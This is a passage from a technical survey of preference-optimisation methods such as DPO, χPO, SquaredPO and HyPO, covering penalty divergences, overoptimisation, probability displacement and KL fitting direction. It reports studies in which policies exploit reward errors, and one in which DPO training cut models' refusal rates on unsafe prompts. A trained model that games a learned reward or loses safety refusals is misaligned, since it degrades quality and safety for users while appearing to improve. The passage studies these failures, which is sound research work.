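| χ² plus KL | 1 | (0.446, 0.370, 0.184) | 0.738 | 1.04 |
| χ² plus KL | 0.5 | (0.295, 0.428, 0.277) | 0.981 | 1.08 |

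The strength of the penalty at a given β depends on the divergence. Near the reference policy, each penalty is approximately ½βf″(1) Σ π_ref(u − 1)², where f″(1) is 1 for the two KL divergences and χ², ½ for Jensen–Shannon, and 2 for χ² plus KL. If β is 1 for the two KL divergences and χ², setting it to 2 for Jensen–Shannon and 0.5 for χ² plus KL makes all five penalties equally strong for small changes.

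With strengths matched in this way, C's probability is 0.250 for χ², 0.277 for χ² plus KL, 0.343 for reverse KL, 0.447 for Jensen–Shannon and 0.480 for forward KL. The order reflects how f′ behaves at large ratios, where it grows linearly for χ², grows logarithmically for reverse KL, and is bounded for Jensen–Shannon and forward KL. The more slowly f′ grows, the less the divergence penalises further increases in the best response's probability.

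Changing the penalty also weakens the Bayesian interpretation. The target is still a well-defined distribution, but it no longer combines evidence as Bayes's rule does, because two successive updates differ from one update on the summed rewards. With a forward KL penalty at β = 1, updating twice on the example's rewards gives (0.103, 0.151, 0.746), while a single update on doubled rewards gives (0.145, 0.140, 0.715).

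### Does a forward KL penalty preserve diversity?

Wang and colleagues are concerned that RLHF makes a model's responses less varied. They attribute this to the "mode-seeking" reverse KL and propose penalties closer to the "mass-covering" forward KL. Those terms describe how a limited model approximates a fixed distribution, which a later section covers. A penalty serves a different purpose, so advice based on those terms does not carry over so easily.

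At β = 1, the example contradicts it. The forward KL policy gives C 48% of the probability, compared with 34% under reverse KL, and has lower entropy. Part of the gap arises because the forward KL policy has moved further towards high reward. Lowering β to 0.81 for reverse KL matches the forward KL policy's expected reward of 1.208 and gives the policy (0.213, 0.366, 0.421). Its entropy is 1.06, still slightly higher than the forward KL policy's 1.05.

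The advice looks better when regularisation is weak. At β = 0.1, the reverse KL policy answers C 99.99% of the time, while the forward KL policy answers C 94.0% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 3.0% of the time. In general, under a forward KL penalty, the ratio π/π_ref never falls below β/(β + R), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Under reverse KL, the ratio can fall exponentially in R/β.

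However, the forward KL penalty keeps probability on bad responses as well as good alternatives. A reverse KL policy with the same expected reward of 1.91 is (0.005, 0.080, 0.915), and its entropy is 0.31, compared with 0.27 for the forward KL policy. The forward KL policy produces A, the worst response, six times as often and B less than half as often. It preserves the range of responses the reference policy might produce, which is only one meaning of diversity and perhaps not the one most users want.

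The forward KL penalty also barely limits the probability of responses that are rare under the reference policy. Suppose that policy produces C once in a million responses, with the odds of A to B still two to one. At β = 1, the reverse KL target gives C a probability of about 5 in a million. The forward KL target gives it a probability of one in three, however rare C is, because the penalty increases only with the probability taken from A and B. If C's high reward were an estimation error, a third of the responses from the forward KL target would be wrong.

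### The 2023 experiments

The experiments in *Beyond Reverse KL* nevertheless seem to support the usual advice. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They sampled 25 responses to each test prompt and measured their variety with self-BLEU, which is lower when responses overlap less, and Distinct-2, the proportion of word pairs that are distinct. The α-divergences range from reverse KL (α = 0) to forward KL (α = 1).

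| Penalty | Preference accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

As the penalty moves towards forward KL, diversity rises almost steadily and accuracy falls. The paper presents this as a trade-off that developers can tune for their application. But the forward KL model's accuracy is barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so its responses may be varied because it learned little and stayed close to the reference model. The comparison cannot rule this out because it omits the reference model and gives one result per penalty instead of a curve over β.

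The shape of the loss makes that explanation plausible. At β = 0.1, fitting a reward difference of 2 requires a margin of 20 nats in DPO. With the forward KL version, if the winner keeps its original probability, the loser's log-probability only needs to fall by 3 nats, because −β/u drops steeply when the ratio u is small. Training on the pair therefore almost stops after a much smaller change to the model. Experimental results at a given β may then have little to do with the diversity of the theoretical optimum.

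Accuracy on pairs was again a poor guide to response quality. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 preferred the Jensen–Shannon model to the reverse KL model, even though the Jensen–Shannon model was slightly less accurate. The Jensen–Shannon model also did better than the α-divergence models, which were slightly ahead of forward KL. Jensen–Shannon is the best-supported alternative in this study, though it increased diversity only a little.

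Wang and colleagues also compared f-DPO with PPO under the same penalties, on the film-review task from the original DPO study. As in that study, the offline method obtained more reward at a given divergence. With forward KL or Jensen–Shannon, PPO became unstable when they subtracted the penalty from the reward, because the penalty varied over a much wider range than reverse KL does. Making the penalty a separate term in the loss worked better. The offline derivation has the practical advantage of avoiding this difficulty.

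Wang and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning can increase the expected calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by at most 2√(2KL), averaged over prompts. The error cannot exceed one, so the bound is uninformative once the divergence passes 0.125 nats, far below the 6 to 10 nats in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. More usefully, Wang and colleagues measured calibration error and found that it grew during training, but less with larger values of β.

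### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) seek a penalty that limits overoptimisation, in which the policy improves according to the learned reward while its true quality declines. They argue that KL penalises large ratios of policy to reference probability too weakly, and that the χ² divergence penalises them by the right amount.

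Their argument begins with the error in the learned rewards. If both responses in each pair come from π_ref, fitting the comparisons keeps the average squared error in reward differences small under π_ref. Call this average ε². A trained policy π produces different responses, and its average error could be larger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most about ε√κ(π), where

κ(π) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)], with y drawn from π.

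This coverage coefficient, κ, equals one plus twice the χ² divergence. It is 1 for the reference policy, and 10 for a policy that samples from the reference and keeps only the best tenth of the responses. For a policy that always gives one response with a reference probability of 1/22,000, κ is 22,000, though the KL divergence is only 10 nats. If that response were ten times rarer under the reference, κ would be ten times larger, but the KL divergence would increase by only 2.3 nats.

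Now suppose the objective includes a penalty of βκ. Ignoring constants, the most a policy can gain by exploiting reward errors is ε√κ − βκ, which is at most ε²/(4β) for any κ. A KL penalty is at most β log κ, which grows more slowly than √κ, so no comparable cap applies until the error reaches the full range of the rewards. Regularisation with χ² is pessimistic in the sense that it discounts a policy's estimated reward according to how unreliable the estimate could be.

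### χPO

A pure χ² penalty fails the condition at zero, so Huang and colleagues add the KL penalty back. The combined generator is ½(u − 1)² + u log u, and its derivative, the link function in the loss, is u + log u. χPO (χ²-preference optimisation) minimises

L(π) = −E[log σ(β(u_w + log u_w) − β(u_l + log u_l))].

The only other change from DPO is to clip the difference inside σ to [−2R, 2R], where the true rewards lie in [0, R]. The logarithm keeps every response's probability positive, and the linear term restrains large ratios. The KL part can have any weight between 0 and 1, however small, without changing the theoretical guarantee.

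At the optimum, no response's ratio exceeds 1 + R/β. With a KL penalty alone, the limit is e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, a response can be at most 11 times as probable under χPO's target as under the reference policy, compared with about 22,000 times under DPO's. In the running example at β = 1, the extra restraint is a drawback, since C's probability rises only from 0.1 to 0.184. The rewards in that example are correct, so there are no reward errors for pessimism to guard against.

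Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response with probability ½, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a fourth response the rest of the time. The safe response has reward ½, one rare response has reward 1, and the other two responses have reward 0. With a probability that does not vanish as n grows, neither rare response appears in the data, so maximum likelihood may assign the reward of 1 to the wrong rare response.

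For n = 10 and β = 0.2, that mistake leads DPO to give the worthless rare response a probability of 53%, compared with 15% for χPO. The true expected reward falls from 0.30 under the reference policy to 0.22 with DPO, but rises to 0.36 with χPO despite the wrong reward.

A larger β, however, fixes DPO's failure in this four-response example. For n = 10,000 and β = 1/log n, about 0.11, DPO's true reward is within roughly 0.01 of the safe response's, a shortfall of the same order as χPO's theoretical guarantee. The example is therefore better evidence that DPO is sensitive to β than that KL regularisation cannot work. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to argue that no β works for DPO.

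### What the guarantee covers

Reinforcement learning theorists distinguish two kinds of guarantee for learning from fixed data. Under all-policy concentrability, the number of comparisons needed grows with the largest κ of any policy the learner might choose, so a single badly covered policy can make that number very large. Under single-policy concentrability, the number depends only on κ(p), where p is the policy the learner hopes to match, so the data need to cover a good policy but not the bad ones.

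χPO has a guarantee of the second kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for every comparison policy p at once, the trained policy π satisfies

E_p[r] − E_π[r] ≲ V e^(2R) √(κ(p) log(|Π|/δ)/n) + βκ(p) + V² e^(4R) log(|Π|/δ)/(βn).

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, V bounds the differences in implicit reward, and ≲ omits a constant factor. The first term is the statistical error in judging p, the second is the error the penalty introduces, and the third is overoptimisation. Increasing β raises the second and lowers the third. With the best β for a given p, only the first term remains, so the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of p is proportional to κ(p)/ε². If β is chosen without knowing κ(p), there is still a guarantee, but with κ(p) in place of its square root.

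Since κ is 1 for the reference policy, the result implies that, with enough data, χPO will not do much worse than the model it started from. Huang and colleagues contrast this with DPO, which needs more data when the worst-covered policy in the class is covered less well.

The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from π_ref, and that training finds the policy that minimises the loss. It also assumes that the model can represent the target policy exactly, which excludes the misspecified case that Gopalan and colleagues studied. Datasets such as UltraFeedback violate the sampling assumption because their responses come from many models.

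The single-policy guarantee relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee for general preferences, which may contain cycles. In their construction, the best policy has good coverage and there are only two candidate preference models, yet the worst-case error is at least 1/8 even with unlimited data. For general preferences, they propose an iterative version of χPO based on self-play, which needs broader coverage.

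The bound also doesn't give useful numbers for a real language model. The required number of comparisons contains a factor of e^(4R), which is about 3,000 when R = 2 and nearly 500 million when R = 5. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, log|Π| could be as large as 11 billion. The theorem shows how the requirements change with coverage, but evidence that χPO works in practice has to come from experiments.

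### Tests of χPO

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The results below include standard errors over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
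| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods perform almost equally well. DPO collapses when β is too small and deteriorates with longer training, while χPO remains usable, though it also gets worse after four passes at β = 0.05. At the same β, χPO's policy had a much lower KL divergence from the reference. Some of that advantage comes from the penalty's strength rather than its shape, because χPO's penalty is twice as strong as DPO's near the reference policy. Doubling β for DPO would test how much, but a factor of two seems unlikely to explain the collapse at β = 0.005, since χPO at that value did far better than DPO at β = 0.05 after four passes.

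Pipano and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the same summarisation task. They set β = 0.01, a common choice for DPO, and used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's summaries with the original model's.

| Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2 ± 0.8% | 51.8 ± 1.0% |
| 2 | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 45.0 ± 1.1% |
| 4 | 48.3 ± 1.1% | 34.7 ± 1.3% |

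As in the smaller model, χPO declines far less than DPO with repeated training but has no advantage after one pass. The one-pass models had length-adjusted win rates of 29.3% (χPO) and 29.6% (DPO) on AlpacaEval 2, and MT-Bench scores of 7.900 and 7.925. Pipano and colleagues were proposing a competing loss and had no reason to favour χPO, which makes their confirmation of its robustness more credible.

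Neither method improved Llama much in this test, so the test is more informative about avoiding damage than about gaining quality. Both studies also used a single summarisation dataset for the repeated-training comparison. On this evidence, χPO is a sensible choice when developers cannot easily tune β or tell when to stop training, but a well-tuned DPO run that stops in time seems to do just as well.

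## Unseen responses and falling probabilities

A preference dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the responses a model could give. A pairwise loss has no term for the others, so training can change their probabilities a great deal without changing the loss.

### Policies with the same loss

The losses of DPO, IPO and SLiC depend on the policy only through the margin, which is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. Multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged. Suppose the dataset for the running example compares only B with A, and raters prefer B 73.1% of the time. At β = 1, every policy with a margin of 1 for B over A minimises the DPO loss.

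| Policy (A, B, C) | Odds of B against A | DPO loss | KL(π‖π_ref) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | 1.36 | 0.582 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| (0.010, 0.0136, 0.976) | 1.36 | 0.582 | 2.14 | −0.18 |

The first policy is the RLHF target, and the second almost always answers C. C happens to be the best response, but the data contain no evidence of that, and the loss would be the same if C were gibberish.

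Rafailov and colleagues prove a similar result for whole datasets in their study of overoptimisation. They write each comparison as a vector with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for every other response. The loss depends on the policy's log-ratios only through their products with these vectors. Because there are far more responses than comparisons, many changes to the log-ratios leave all the products unchanged.

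In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, the dataset contains one label for response 1 over response 2, one label for 2 over 1, and nothing about response 3. Any policy that makes the first two equally likely minimises the DPO loss, even if it gives response 3 nearly all the probability. They use the conflicting labels to meet a condition of their theorem. A single comparison would also meet it, but only the conflicting labels give the loss a finite minimum.

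*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) considers pairs that share no responses and have one label each, so no labels conflict. Minimising the DPO loss requires the probabilities of the losing responses to go to zero, but those of the winning responses only have to stay positive. For example, if raters always prefer B to A, a policy with probabilities of 10^(−12) for A and 10^(−6) for B has a loss of 5 × 10^(−7) at β = 1, although it practically never gives the winning response. As with other unanimous labels, a larger β only slows the approach to such a policy.

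RLHF has the same gap in its data, but a fitted reward model gives C a definite reward, and the KL penalty limits that reward's effect on the policy. With rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, any reward between 0 and 2 for C gives it a probability between 6.6% and 34.3% at β = 1. The reward model would have to give C a reward of 6.4 to produce the second policy in the table.

### When a winner should become less likely

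Probability displacement is the fall in the probabilities of both winner and loser during preference training. The RLHF target itself can require this fall, so displacement is not always a failure. The target lowers the probability of every response whose reward is below β log Z, whether or not it won its comparison. If C's reward were 3 instead of 2, the target at β = 1 would be (0.175, 0.238, 0.587). B would fall from 0.3 to 0.238 even though raters prefer it to A.

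In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue that displacement is desirable when the dataset contains only mediocre responses and the model can generalise from them to better ones. They add that DPO can instead raise the probability of poor responses if the model does not generalise correctly.

Some of the fall also comes from the usual order of training. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the winning responses before preference training, so the winners resemble samples from π_ref. The average log-ratio over such samples is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. For the RLHF target in the running example, this average is −0.27. In the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, win rates first improved as the winners' average log-probability fell, then declined as it fell further.

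Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign if those responses are as good as the winner and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Where the probability goes

Displacement would not occur in the running example if the policy had a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response. Each step on the pair would raise B's logit and lower A's by the same amount. Gradient descent from the reference policy would stop at (0.380, 0.516, 0.104), with C's probability almost unchanged. The degenerate optima would still exist, but training would not reach them. A neural network uses the same parameters for many responses, so a step that separates the logits of two responses also changes the logits of others.

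Razin and colleagues showed this with single-token answers. They gave models a statement and trained them with DPO to prefer one token over another as the reply, using one prompt per run. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
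| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |

The largest fall was harmless because the probability moved to other ways of writing the same word, so the size of a fall is a poor measure of the damage.

A language model scores a token by taking the inner product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. Suppose No is the winner, with vector (1, 0), Never is the loser, with (0.9, −0.5), and Yes has (−0.5, 1). The winner minus the loser is (0.1, 0.5), whose inner product is 0.1 with No, −0.16 with Never and 0.45 with Yes. Yes gains most because subtracting two similar vectors removes most of what they have in common, including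 the part that meant "no".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the sums of the hidden vectors over the winner, H_w, and the loser, H_l. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖², and higher values predict more displacement. The derivation makes the strong simplification that hidden vectors are freely adjustable, but the prediction held up well when models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in the CHES ranking. Winners lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained it in those with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

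Fisch and colleagues analyse a simpler model, in which a response's probability depends only on how often it uses each word. Suppose the vocabulary has four equally likely words, the winner is "a b c" and the loser is "a b d". The shared words cancel, so DPO raises the probability of c and lowers that of d. At β = 0.1, fitting a preference of 73.1% requires a margin of 10. As the margin grows to 10, the winner's probability rises from 1.6% to 2.2% and then falls to 0.004%. Meanwhile, "c c c" reaches 96%, although it was never part of a comparison, because it repeats the word that distinguished the winner from the loser.

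In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) attribute displacement to an imbalance in the gradients. As the loser's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to that probability becomes very large, while the derivative with respect to the winner's probability vanishes. This imbalance depends on the choice of variable, since the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. But the log-probability derivatives both shrink as the margin grows, so training on a pair with a very improbable loser does little to raise the winner's probability when training on other pairs lowers it. In a small network with four prompts and ten responses, Yan and colleagues found that the winners' probabilities rose at first, then fell as probability shifted to responses outside the dataset.

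### A safety failure

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an attempt to make models refuse unsafe requests. For each unsafe prompt, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model they were about to train, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. If both responses refused or both complied, the researchers used a reward model to choose between them. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals.

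After DPO on these pairs, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training had moved probability away from refusals in general, much as training a model to prefer No over Never had moved it to Yes. A trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result, because the preference labels did not favour helpful responses over refusals.

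Adding a supervised term, which raises the winners' log-likelihood, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tend to have low scores, so the filter mostly keeps them.

### A penalty confined to the dataset

Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to a second optimisation problem that leads to the same loss. The original problem maximises expected reward minus βD_f(π‖π_ref), while the second keeps only the penalty terms for responses in the dataset. At the second problem's optimum, those responses still satisfy r(y) = βf′(u(y)) + λ, where u is π/π_ref, so λ cancels as it did in f-DPO and the loss is unchanged.

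The optimal policies can be very different. If the best unseen response has reward r̂, at least as high as any in the dataset, the restricted problem lets the policy move probability to it without penalty. The policy does so until

f′(u(y)) = (r(y) − r̂)/β

for every stored response. The right-hand side is zero or negative, so u(y) cannot exceed the value at which f has its minimum. DPO's generator, u log u, has its minimum at 1/e, so every stored response falls to at most 37% of its reference probability. For χPO the limit is 56.7%. Pipano and colleagues call a generator displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above.

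In the running example with C unseen and β = 1, the restricted problem has these solutions:

| Generator f(u) | Minimum at | π/π_ref for A and B | Policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u log u (DPO) | 0.368 | 0.050, 0.135 | (0.030, 0.041, 0.930) |
| ½(u − 1)² + u log u (χPO) | 0.567 | 0.120, 0.278 | (0.072, 0.084, 0.844) |
| ½(log u)² (SquaredPO) | 1 | 0.426, 0.567 | (0.256, 0.170, 0.574) |

When the minimum is moved to 1, probabilities are no longer forced to fall, but A and B still lose about half of theirs. Pipano and colleagues claim only that the condition is necessary for preventing displacement. The position of the minimum also does not determine how the losses rank. Halving β for χPO, which makes its penalty as strong as DPO's near the reference, reduces its ratios to 0.018 and 0.120, below DPO's.

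The argument also does not explain why training would approach the restricted optimum when the full optimum has the same loss. The loss contains no information about r̂. The restricted problem shows how far the loss allows probabilities to fall, but explaining why they fall still requires considering shared parameters.

### SquaredPO

Pipano and colleagues chose f(u) = ½(log u)² for their own method, SquaredPO. Its derivative is f′(u) = (log u)/u, which goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so the f-DPO substitution works. The loss is

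L(π) = −E[log σ(β(log u_w)/u_w − β(log u_l)/u_l)].

This is DPO with β replaced by β/u for each response. A response whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its reference value has an effective β ten times as large.

In DPO, the gradient pushes the log-probabilities of the winner and loser equally in opposite directions. SquaredPO multiplies each push by (1 − log u)/u, where u is the response's probability divided by its probability under the reference policy. This factor is 1 at the reference policy and 33 when u = 0.1, so a winner that has fallen further than its loser is pushed up more strongly than the loser is pushed down. The factor is negative above u = e, so the loss lowers the probability of a winner that is more than 2.7 times as probable as under the reference policy.

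Pipano and colleagues included SquaredPO in the Llama-3-8B-Instruct summarisation test described earlier, with β = 0.01. The table gives win rates against the original model after one, two and four epochs (passes through the data).

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7% | 51.8 ± 1.0% |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1% | 45.0 ± 1.1% |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7% | 34.7 ± 1.3% |

χPO's win rate also declined slightly, so SquaredPO was the most stable of the three. After one epoch it was almost level with DPO on general benchmarks, with a length-adjusted win rate of 29.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 7.924 on MT-Bench.

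Displacement was also milder with SquaredPO. Among winners whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. For Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO. Winners still lost probability under SquaredPO, but the extreme falls disappeared.

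We would also expect a win rate near 51% from a model that has barely changed. At β = 0.01, fitting a reward difference of 1 requires a margin of 100 nats in DPO, whereas in SquaredPO the loser's log-probability only has to fall by 3.4 nats if the winner's probability stays the same. The win rate may therefore be stable because the loss requires only small changes in log-probability, and not because of the position of the generator's minimum. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would help to separate the two explanations. Pipano and colleagues used settings chosen for DPO, so tuning might improve SquaredPO's first-epoch result. They also acknowledge that they measured win rates with only one model and one training dataset, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the full model.

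### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Researchers knew about overoptimisation in RLHF before anyone studied it in DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained a second reward model on its labels. They measured how the gold score changed as they optimised against the second model.

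Rafailov and colleagues found that a formula from that work also fits DPO, IPO and SLiC. The formula gives the win rate as d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), so the win rate rises to a peak and then falls as d grows. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the fit is not strong evidence that the two kinds of training fail for the same reason.

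In RLHF, the usual explanation is that the policy generates unfamiliar responses and the reward model overrates some of them. Direct methods never score new responses during training, but their implicit reward is a function of the policy, so any error in how that reward generalises to unseen responses is also an error in the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues isolated this effect in a small artificial problem. They fine-tuned a recurrent network on one sequence, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. IPO's finite target for the margin did not prevent this, because the margin does not determine the pair's total probability.

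Some of the faulty generalisation in language models concerns length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted its implicit reward on held-out prompts. Length was a much better predictor in the model with 1 billion parameters than in those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion, and the smallest model also began to overoptimise almost immediately. Penalising length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop overoptimisation, so the models must have been exploiting other features too.

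### Sampling from the policy

The earlier squared penalty example showed that an average over stored pairs of A and B cannot reflect a shift of probability to C. The reverse KL penalty in RLHF can reflect this shift because it is averaged over the policy's own samples, which include C.

Song and colleagues express the difference as two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires π(y)/π_ref(y) to stay below a fixed constant for every response and every policy the model can represent. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a near-optimal policy, whereas RLHF needs only local coverage, because its KL penalty keeps the policy within that distance of the reference.

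Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the preference pairs are sampled from it. C never appears in the data, so the DPO loss allows the policy to give C any probability below one. RLHF rules C out because the reverse KL is infinite whenever C's probability is positive. A real language model gives every response some probability, but most responses are so unlikely that the dataset will never contain them.

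Limiting the KL divergence is still not a complete safeguard. Song and colleagues note that if the divergence is at most ε, a response with probability p under the policy can be up to about e^(ε/p) times as probable as under the reference. For ε = 10 and p = 0.5, that is a factor of about 485 million. Local coverage must therefore also be assumed, so the separation theorem is weaker than the word "sufficient" might suggest.

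Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds a reverse KL term to the DPO loss and estimates it from responses that the policy generates during training. It needs no reward model and no labels for the new responses, but it does require the generation step that offline methods were meant to avoid. Song and colleagues report higher GPT-4 win rates and lower reverse KL than DPO on Reddit summaries, and better results on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

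### Choosing a remedy

In the running example, the data only compare B with A. An added term with a very small weight selects one of the policies with the lowest DPO loss, and different terms can select different policies.

| Added term | Policy selected (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the winner | (0.424, 0.576, 0) |
| Forward KL, averaged over responses from π_ref | (0.382, 0.518, 0.100) |
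| Reverse KL, averaged over responses from π | (0.377, 0.512, 0.112) |

The likelihood term keeps probability on the pair by taking it all from C, the best response. Both KL terms leave C close to its reference probability of 0.1. Forward KL is more practical because developers can sample from the frozen reference model once, before training. Neither KL term provides evidence that C should be more probable, which has to come from a judgement on C or a reward model that generalises correctly.

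Fisch and colleagues take the second route by fitting a separate reward model and training the policy's implicit reward differences to match its scores. Their distillation loss is

E[(r(y_1) − r(y_2) − β(log u_1 − log u_2))²].

Finite scores give finite margins, which removes the degenerate optima caused by unanimous labels. But the loss still depends only on margins, so distilling scores for responses A and B does not constrain the probability of a third response, C. Fisch and colleagues' proof that distillation recovers the RLHF optimum requires pairs that cover every response. The pairs need no human labels, so developers can at least add many more of them. Fisch and colleagues also propose adding a forward KL term, which corresponds to optimising against the least favourable of several plausible rewards.

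They tested these ideas on summaries, deliberately biasing the training data by varying how often the longer summary won. When it won at most half the time, all the distilled methods beat DPO and IPO, as scored by the reward model that had supplied the labels. An ensemble of five reward models generally did best in that range, but its members differed in exactly the bias under test, an advantage developers may lack in practice. An ensemble made from successive checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. Adding forward KL to ordinary DPO, without distillation, did not match the distilled methods.

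On a dataset of helpful dialogue without the added bias, the ensemble method beat the supervised model 65.8% of the time, while DPO beat it 64.2% of the time. Distillation therefore seems most useful when the preference data are known to be skewed. The experiments measured quality but not displacement, so they do not show that fewer preferred responses lost probability.

Fresh samples help only if they are drawn during training. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the same models that Razin and colleagues then trained, and displacement was still catastrophic. Sampling once before training makes the stored responses typical of the starting model, but it does not penalise responses the model starts to produce later. HyPO penalises these by sampling throughout training, and collecting new judgements on those samples would also correct mistaken rewards.

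Developers who must work with stored pairs can take two simple precautions, removing near-duplicate comparisons and adding a supervised or forward KL term. SquaredPO is a reasonable option when training may run too long, though the evidence for it is narrower. Whichever they choose, they should read samples from the trained model, because the loss and the winners' log-probabilities don't show which responses have become more probable.

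## Fitting the target policy: forward and reverse KL

The reward, β and the penalty divergence define a target policy. Training then fits the model to this target by minimising a second divergence, the fitting divergence. RLHF uses reverse KL for both, since its penalty is KL(π‖π_ref) and maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*). The two choices are independent, so a developer can keep the same target and fit the model to it with forward KL, KL(π*‖π), instead.

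If the model can express π*, every divergence that is zero only when two distributions coincide has the same optimum. The direction of the KL matters when the model can't express π*, or when training stops before reaching it.

### A target the model cannot match

Suppose a model answers in two words and picks each word's language independently, French with probability p and English otherwise. It gives two English words with probability (1 − p)², a mixture with probability 2p(1 − p), and two French words with probability p². Users accept either language but dislike mixtures, so the target probabilities, in the same order, are (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), which no value of p produces.

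| Best fit under | p | Policy (English, mixed, French) | KL(π*‖π) | KL(π‖π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.5 | (0.250, 0.500, 0.250) | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Reverse KL | 0.024 | (0.953, 0.047, 0.001) | 2.96 | 0.67 |

Forward KL averages over the target's responses, so it is large when the policy gives little probability to anything the target often produces. This model can cover both languages only by mixing them half the time. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so it penalises mixtures heavily and the absence of French very little. A policy with p = 0.976 fits just as well under reverse KL, so the choice of language is arbitrary. Forward KL is usually called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", a mode being a peak of the distribution.

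Fitting with forward KL can even leave the reference policy unchanged. If that policy has p = 0.5, this target arises at β = 1 when the reward for an answer in a single language is 3.89 higher than for a mixture. The forward fit is then the reference policy, with J = 1.95 if mixtures get zero reward. The reverse fit reaches J = 2.55, but this comparison necessarily favours it, because a policy's J rises as its reverse KL from the target falls.

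The direction of the KL also affects how training approaches a target that the model can express. If each response in the running example has its own logit, one small gradient step from the reference policy towards the β = 1 target raises C's logit three times as much as B's under forward KL. Under reverse KL, the step raises both equally, because the gradient weights each response by its current probability and C is rare. A short training run would therefore produce a different model under each KL, even though training with either would eventually reach π*.

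### Weighted likelihood and f-DPG

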